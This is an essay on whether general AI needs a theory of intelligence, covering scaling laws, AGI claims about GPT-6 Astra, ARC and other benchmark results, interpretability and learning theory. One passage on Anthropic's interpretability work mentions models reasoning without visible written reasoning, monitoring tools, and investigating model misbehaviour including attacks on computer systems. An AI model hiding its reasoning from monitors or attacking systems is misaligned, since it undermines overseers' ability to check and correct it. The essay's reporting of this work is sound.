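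Engineers designed the mechanism that a transformer uses to move information between tokens. At each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, which it learns to do in training. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", scores of 2 for "trophy" and 0 for "suitcase" would become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the information passed to "it" would come from "trophy".

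The Google team that developed the transformer tested it mainly on translation, and liked it partly because it ran fast on parallel chips. In 2020, team member Noam Shazeer published several variants of one part of the network. They worked better than the standard version, but he offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Some of these variants are now common in large language models.

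The last main ingredient is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker or a human judge scores them, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. One common method weights each attempt by the difference between its score and the average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its work without being shown how during that stage.

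Today's systems combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of years of research and big bets on pre-training (the text-prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. The builders knew a good deal of calculus, statistics and chip engineering. They could also explain why some abilities would help predict text, such as why correct diagnosis would help predict the medical case reports. But they could not work out in advance whether training would produce those abilities, or how the finished network would implement them.

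### A formula for the average error

What they could predict was the loss. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a scaling law to the results. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they then built with it:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

- *L* is the average loss per token.
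- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The fit gave 1.69.
- *A* and *α* set how much loss comes from having too few parameters. The fit gave 406.4 and 0.34.
- *B* and *β* do the same for too little text. The fit gave 410.7 and 0.28.

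Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Since (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 is about 4,868 and (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 is about 2,517, the law predicts:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / 4,868 + 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using a similar amount of computation. The law predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, so the smaller model should be better, and it was. Companies had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Gundlach and colleagues credit the correction of this mistake with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency.

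The published numbers were slightly wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization, reconstructed the data from a chart in 2024 and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The DeepMind researchers traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The refit changed all five numbers:

| | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
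| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

Refitting the formula hardly affected its predictions but changed the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the refitted formula gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other experiments, while the published one implied several times as many.

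Companies now fit their own scaling laws, because the numbers depend on the training text and the network design. Before training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran small experiments to estimate the best model size and amount of text for its computing budget. The estimate was about 402 billion parameters and 16.5 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta built a model of almost that size. It also trained an 8-billion-parameter version on some 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is far more than the ratio that minimizes training compute under any such law, but a small model takes less compute each time somebody uses it. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which requires a different formula, and the leading companies publish little about their latest training methods.

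### Why the loss does not reveal the abilities

A model could learn arithmetic without anyone noticing it in the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from guessing among ten digits to always being right. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023. The correction to the Chinchilla law changed the predicted loss for Chinchilla by about 160 times as much.

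OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows how well a model's performance could be predicted in practice. The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one test, which asks whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

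Some sudden jumps in ability come from how people score the tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit this rises to 33%, and at 95% to 77%. The skill grows steadily, but anyone who counts only perfect answers sees a sudden jump. This helps explain the jumps, but nobody can use it to tell beforehand which skills will grow, or why.

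### What they had built by the autumn of 2026

Greg Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified, Fried reported. Jensen Huang was unequivocal, writing on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) treats the announcement partly as marketing, because Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February and sold it the chips. Huang had already said the same thing in March, before Astra existed, according to Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). His post did not define AGI. Elsewhere he has used a fairly easy definition, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives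 as top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardized tests in a range of fields. His claim is reasonable by that standard, which an earlier model may already have met.

The AGI Society, which links researchers through a conference and a journal, assessed Astra against the tests people have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test is generally accepted. The proposals include holding a conversation like a person, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a degree, and doing the jobs people are paid to do. Some require a robot body. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for one that requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain.

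Astra's scores varied widely across current benchmarks. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and up to 99.9% on the ARC puzzles. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), which tests operating a computer, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), which tests command-line work, and AutomationBench (41.4%). These lower scores are impressive for one system, but they are weak evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

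On the day Astra was released, Gary Marcus, who later criticized Huang for offering no evidence, called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He later judged Huang's claim against ten requirements from a list he had written with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

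Mathematics is one of the fields where a computer can check the answers, and AI has produced extraordinary results there. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. A more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, so the AGI Society is right that Astra did not achieve this alone. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Byrnes had used this 1859 problem as an example of an idea nobody could find. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a version of the generalized hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

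At least in mathematics, these proofs counter Larson's suggestion that a network only repeats guesses people have already made, because there were no existing proofs to copy. AI has now made some revolutionary discoveries, though the San Diego scholars did not require them before calling a machine generally intelligent.

### Questions that are easy for people

*Humanity's First Exam* is a Google benchmark at the opposite end of the difficulty scale. One of its 544 questions asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four variations on one task, and each model answers every question six times. A model gets full credit for a family only if it reliably answers all four questions correctly.

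Suppose that a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 95.8%. But if someone picks four of the six answers to that fourth question at random, there is only a 1 in 3 chance that all four are correct, so the model's consistency score for the family is 33%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 answers in a family |
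|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

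These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of a sample of the questions right on a single try, a lower score than any model in the table, even though Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. The researchers didn't test whether people could be right 16 times in a row. They also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the set unusually hard for AI.

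The models tended to do well on the kinds of question that people found hardest, such as logical deduction, and badly on those that people found easiest. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation, with 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variations produced 11 wrong answers in total. Human checkers had found nothing unclear about that variation. A company with a good theory of its models should be able to predict which variation would cause trouble, and a scaling law doesn't help with that.

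### How far the builders understand the result

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the field's best-known teams. The team publishes its work on a site called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, whose introduction says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

For years the team's main aim was to explain a network completely by breaking it into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts produce its behaviour. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete explanation has proved difficult. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in some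 of its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

The need has become more urgent because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it solves problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, including attacks on real computer systems. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind in 2025.

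Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most researchers were wrong to conclude that nobody can read networks directly. They had seen that many neurons, the units inside a network, seem to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They inferred that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons. In the image network that persuaded much of the field, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them did.

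Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, has a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models have short descriptions and behave predictably.

If they are right, networks are much less opaque than Anthropic's introduction implies. But a correct description of every neuron would be a very long parts list, and it wouldn't be a theory of intelligence, just as a list of every protein in a cell isn't a theory of evolution. Somebody might still find the theory by studying the list. Either way, researchers are coming to understand these networks years after building them.

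### "This is not general intelligence"

Defenders of the necessity claim can deny that the machines are AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before Astra's release, Marcus and two colleagues argue that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that because AGI is "general", there will probably never be a single test for it.

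This objection would gain support if models kept failing a set of tasks, fixed in advance, that ordinary people can do, even as the models improved in other ways. The support would be stronger if models failed more often on less familiar tasks. Google's exam provides a little evidence of this. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed a changed detail. But the best models seldom made any mistake, and the newest was the most consistent. The Marcus–Brundage list is a better test because it was written before the results were known. If no system has passed eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, the date Marcus set for his predictions, the objection will look stronger.

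The objection holds for now under a demanding definition, such as outperforming people at most paid work, but fails under the San Diego scholars' definition. Even where it holds, it only leaves open the possibility that general intelligence requires a theory. Defenders of that claim would still have to show that whatever machines lack requires a theory, and much of what machines lacked when Deutsch and Larson first made their arguments has since been achieved without one.

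### "The scaling laws are the theory"

One could argue that the builders had a theory all along, the Chinchilla scaling law. It has only five fitted numbers, and it made correct predictions that guided the construction of very expensive machines, which most proposed theories of intelligence have not done.

But the law is a regularity whose numbers come from measurement, like the Wright brothers' lift equation. It predicts the loss only for one kind of network on one kind of text. It doesn't explain why the loss should fall in this way, or why a lower loss should make a network able to write a legal argument. It also doesn't apply to other learners. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's training text contained, and still learns to speak and reason.

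A scaling law would more plausibly count as a theory of intelligence if researchers could derive its exponents from something more basic, apply them to a new design without refitting, and predict particular abilities before training. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score was a step toward such predictions. Someone who thinks a theory is necessary could instead count any measured regularity as a theory. That would make the necessity claim much easier to accept, since almost everyone who builds a complicated machine measures something. But it would no longer be Deutsch and Larson's claim, because the theory they had in mind was not just a more accurate curve.

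### "The theory is in the data or the design"

Another answer is that the theory exists but nobody has stated it. Intelligent minds produced human writing, so a network that learns from it may absorb the principles of intelligence along with the facts. On this view, companies have copied intelligence without discovering how it works.

This probably explains where much of the ability came from, but it does not support the claim that a theory is necessary. That claim is that people must have the theory before they can build the machine, and principles that nobody can state, check or apply to a new design do not meet that condition.

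Experiments could still show how much general ability depends on human data. If a network became generally capable after training only on material no person had produced, such as games against itself or simulated worlds, the principles could not have come from people's writing. DeepSeek's experiment is weaker evidence, because its model had already learned from text full of people checking their work. The opposite view would gain support if someone extracted a short set of principles from the writing or from a trained network, and engineers could use them to build a capable system with very little text.

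The theory might instead be implicit in the designers' choices, since an inductive bias that suits the world has to come from somewhere, and engineers chose the transformer, the training goal and the rewards. But Shazeer's appeal to divine benevolence suggests that some of those choices came from trial and error. Anthropic also learned by experiment which training made its models behave better. Training a model on dilemmas much like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AIs, had a wider effect, although this material looked nothing like the tests.

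The best evidence for a hidden theory would be a document, written before a training run, in which the designers derive a choice from principles of intelligence and predict what it will enable the model to do. Astra may be a case to check. Marcus argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when Astra was found to write such models itself while working through unfamiliar puzzles. If OpenAI designed Astra to do this because its researchers had come to agree with him, a theoretical idea about intelligence helped to build it. If Astra learned to do it during training because it earned rewards, nobody needed the idea. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how Astra works for outsiders to tell which happened.

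## The ARC tests: one researcher's definition of intelligence put to the test

The unfamiliar puzzles for which Astra wrote its symbolic models come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet designed the first version to go with a new definition of intelligence. He published both in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which he wrote alone while working at Google. He wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make progress on the puzzles.

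### Skill, divided by what went into it

Chollet's starting point is that developers can buy skill. With enough practice data or enough hand-written rules, they can make a program good at almost any fixed task, and its performance then reveals little about how it would cope with a new one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. In outline, each task adds this much to a system's score:

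value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much the people making the comparison care about it.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice.
- Generalization difficulty is how much someone would have to change the simplest program that handles the practice examples before it could handle the test, given what the system already contained.

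Chollet averages this over a chosen range of tasks and lowers the score of a system that only sometimes learns them. Like Hutter, he measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. System A starts with 10 bits of it and gains 40 from practice. The simplest program that fits A's practice examples still needs 30 bits of changes to solve the task. If value and skill are both 1, A scores 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6. System B starts with 80 bits, gains 10 and needs 5 bits of changes, so it scores 0.05 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.06. Both systems solve the task, but A's score is more than ten times as high.

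Generalization difficulty is the least obvious part. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. Chollet concludes that an intelligent system has to prepare for situations that the simplest summary of its past would not cover.

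As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not claim that his was the "one true" definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence, but probably not all of it.

### One puzzle

ARC was Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. It had 1,000 puzzles, of which he kept 200 secret so that developers could not prepare for them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid exactly. Here is a one-row version of a puzzle in Chollet's paper, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares:

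| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R | B R · · |
| Test | · B · · · · R | ? |

"Move red three squares to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves two squares to the left. "Move red toward blue until they touch" fits both, so the answer is · B R · · · ·. Most people see this at once because they already think of coloured squares as objects that can move and bump into each other. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to this kind of basic knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists think people have from birth or soon after. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts learned at school.

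He suggested solving them by program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. A researcher would first write a special programming language with commands such as "move" and "until touching". But the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. With 20 commands, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten, so the search needs a way to estimate which ones are worth trying.

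### From zero to saturation

Chollet was right about the language models of the next few years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20% with a program search that used no neural network. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by Chollet and colleagues.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, which now runs the tests and offers money for open solutions. Chollet argued at the time that making language models larger would not lead to AGI, because they mostly retrieve and apply patterns stored during training.

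On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7% at an estimated $20 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later raised the first estimate to about $200, which would put the cost of the higher-scoring run at roughly $34,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

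ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine more rules. At least two members of the public had solved each one without training. At launch, language models that did not reason before answering scored 0%, and reasoning models scored in single digits. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's results table. The 2026 competition, whose entries must run offline on limited hardware, ended in December with a winning score of 91.25% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*).

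ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of possible actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with the median person who completed it. To get 100%, a system must finish every level in no more actions than that person. The best model scored 0.51% at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

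### The same model with and without its memory

A game can last hundreds of moves, and the test software sends the model a new request for each one. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The second setup uses an adapter for each company's own software. With OpenAI's adapter, the model's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and the software condenses the older parts of a long game so that the model can keep using them.

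OpenAI had pressed for this in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous open problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company blamed the test software. ARC Prize replied that it used one setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. It has published both kinds of score since September:

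| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores at six settings, from no extra reasoning to the maximum. They ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, and from 17.5% to 62.7% without it. What Astra mostly lacked in the standard setup was therefore a way to retain what it had worked out.

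The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their thoughts after every move. It also fits Chollet's definition, which applies to a whole system, including whatever its developers built around the network. A general-purpose memory contains nothing about how to solve a particular game, so it would hardly count as a prior. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to win in the standard setup, and the adapter prevents outsiders from inspecting part of what the model carries forward.

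The adapter results also contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that AI would keep needing more actions than people even in games it could finish. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's formula rates a system as less intelligent the more experience it needs, and in these games Astra now needs less than people do.

### Did the machines succeed in Chollet's way?

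Chollet accepted o3's result as a real breakthrough but did not think it refuted him. He suggested that o3 used a neural network to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning for each puzzle. On this view, the chains were programs written in ordinary language. He was guessing, since OpenAI had not explained how the model worked. OpenAI's researchers described o3 more simply, as a language model trained with more reinforcement learning.

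GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is better evidence that size alone was not enough. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but it did not reason before answering. It scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1, far below o3, and less than 1% on ARC-AGI-2.

Experiments that use the same model in two ways point in the same direction. The company Poetiq wrote software that has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it, check the result and fix the errors (The Decoder). This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31 (ARC Prize). In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan inside it. Their system reached 99% on the public games before Astra came out, without changing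 the models' parameters. However, when a game went badly, they replayed it with a second model and kept the better score, which inflates the result.

Astra did something similar without being told to. When researchers gave it a place to run code, it built new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, and then checked the programs' predictions against the game.

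All this supports Chollet's view that AI lacked a way to work out a new program for each new task. But he was wrong about where that ability would come from. In 2019 he thought researchers would have to hard-code people's basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space into a special language, a step he called critical to progress toward general AI. The successful systems mostly write programs in ordinary programming languages, and they got their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text and code.

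Search without that training does much worse. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program search with no neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard, more than either had managed alone. A top-ranked entry from 2026 used agents running on an open language model, which wrote and tested programs and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits the entry's score to many complementary choices rather than any single component. That sounds more like Hanson's account of progress than like one decisive idea.

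### What the scores leave out

A test of Chollet's definition should count priors as well as experience. ARC tries to hold priors constant by using only knowledge that everyone has, but a language model starts with far more. Companies can train models on the public puzzles and on millions of artificial ones like them. Chollet and colleagues described a test that showed Google's Gemini 3 only numbers and never mentioned ARC, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. They concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that performance still depended on how much relevant knowledge a model had absorbed.

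Networks trained from scratch are a fairer test of efficiency. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, using only ARC's own puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. These systems are improving quickly but still score well below people and large language models.

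Even efficiency in the everyday sense of cost is hard to judge from a score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

Critics also doubt that the puzzles measure anything general. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's approach risks defining AGI so narrowly that the test measures only skill at one class of puzzle. The results table gives this some support. In October 2026 a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the setup, but a measure of general learning ability should not depend so much on whether the problem is a puzzle or a game. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about ARC-AGI-1, which tests whether a model can draw the right grid but not whether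 it can use the same rule in closely related ways.

In 2019, Chollet had made the bolder prediction that a machine that solved ARC as well as people would be able to learn a range of tasks close to the human range from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might have shortcuts that required no intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's results fit his warning better than his prediction. It scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but less than half that on AutomationBench, so a near-perfect ARC score does not ensure reliable performance on other tasks.

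ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, and it did not call Astra one. The test's games are small and have fixed rules and goals, while the real world is more open-ended. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After o3's result, Chollet proposed that we will know AGI has arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. They still could in 2026, when people far outscored Astra on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Chollet's standard lets him replace every test that machines pass, which a sceptic could object to, but only while he can find new tasks that people can do and machines cannot. He will run out of such tasks if he is wrong that machines fall short of AGI.

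### A definition, a measure and a bet

Chollet's definition of intelligence and his series of tests that partly measure it do not together form a viable theory. His idea that general intelligence works by searching for programs, guided by learned intuition, is closer to an explanation. Because of this idea, he expected, before anyone had the results, that larger text predictors would stall and that systems which adapt to each task would not. But the idea does not specify what the intuition should contain or how a machine should learn it, and companies found answers to both questions by training language models.

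In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, a research company that is trying to turn the idea into a machine by combining deep learning with program synthesis. A search would assemble and test programs, and a neural network would suggest which pieces to try, reducing the trillions of possible combinations to a manageable number. Chollet hopes such a system could learn as efficiently as people and then invent things. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, the ability that Deutsch said in 2012 was missing.

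## Learning mechanics: building the theory after the machines

Chollet began with a definition of intelligence and is still looking for a machine that fits it. Other researchers begin with neural networks that already work and try to explain how they learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that pieces of this explanation already exist. The fourteen researchers call the theory learning mechanics. Mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces, and in training, the slope of the loss acts as the force that changes the network's parameters.

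They compare their project to thermodynamics and aerodynamics, which came after steam engines and aeroplanes, so they accept that the machines came first. They also admit that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

They are hopeful mainly because researchers can observe everything about training, down to every parameter at every step. The obstacle is complexity. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a theorist in the field, adds that physicists usually had to work back from special cases to the basic laws, whereas engineers wrote the basic law of training, the update rule, themselves.

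### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to expect a theory:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Large networks become easier to analyse if theorists treat them as infinitely large.
3. A few overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple formulas.
4. Theorists can work out how some training settings should change with a network's size.
5. Networks with different designs and data often learn similar things.

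A solvable example is a linear network, which only multiplies and adds. Suppose that two weights, *a* and *b*, act one after the other, and training should bring their product, *w*, to a target *s*. If the weights start equal and the steps are small, then:

rate of change of *w* = 2*w*(*s* − *w*)

Learning is slow at first because *w* is close to zero, then speeds up, and slows again near the target. Suppose the data contain a strong pattern with *s* = 3 and a weak one with *s* = 1, each with its own pair of weights, and *w* starts at 0.001 for both. With a step size of 0.01, the network is halfway to the strong pattern after about 135 steps, and by then it has learned about 1.4% of the weak one. It gets halfway to the weak pattern after about 350 steps. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that deep linear networks learn patterns in this order, strongest first, under certain starting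 conditions. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

Treating a network as infinitely large is a method from physics, where the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many molecules but describes a real balloon well. In an infinitely wide network with the usual starting weights, each weight barely moves in training, so the network doesn't learn new features of its data. If the output weights start much smaller, the other weights have to move more, and the network learns new features.

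Scaling laws are the best known of the simple formulas. Another concerns the curvature of the loss. Near a low point shaped like a parabola with curvature *h*, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηh*, where *η* is the step size. If *η* is 0.1 and *h* is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the network jumps from side to side but gets closer to the bottom. If *h* is 21, the factor is −1.1, and each jump takes it further away. The jumps start to grow when *h* passes 2/*η*, which is 20 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when a network trains on all its data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2/*η* and stays there. Theorists later worked out that the jumps themselves push the network toward flatter regions, which keeps training from diverging.

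Two image generators with different designs can learn so similarly that they produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal activity also becomes more like that of vision models, though the size of this effect depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They use "fundamental" to mean that it should start from the equations of training, and "humble" to mean that it should include a statement of where it stops working. These demands overlap with Wang's criteria, but Wang was asking for a theory of intelligence.

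They see learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks and interpretability as the biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activity. Learning mechanics might show when that assumption holds and how the parts these researchers find in a network develop during training. In return, interpretability researchers give theorists discoveries to explain. The study of a model's abilities, personality and goals would be a third level, psychology.

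### A rule for carrying settings from small models to large ones

The most useful result so far concerns settings such as the step size. A company can find a good step size for a small network by trying many, but it can't afford to train its largest model dozens of times. It would like to reuse the small network's setting, but the best step size usually changes with the network's width, the number of units in a layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best step size for a simple image network shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, and that the best setting for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

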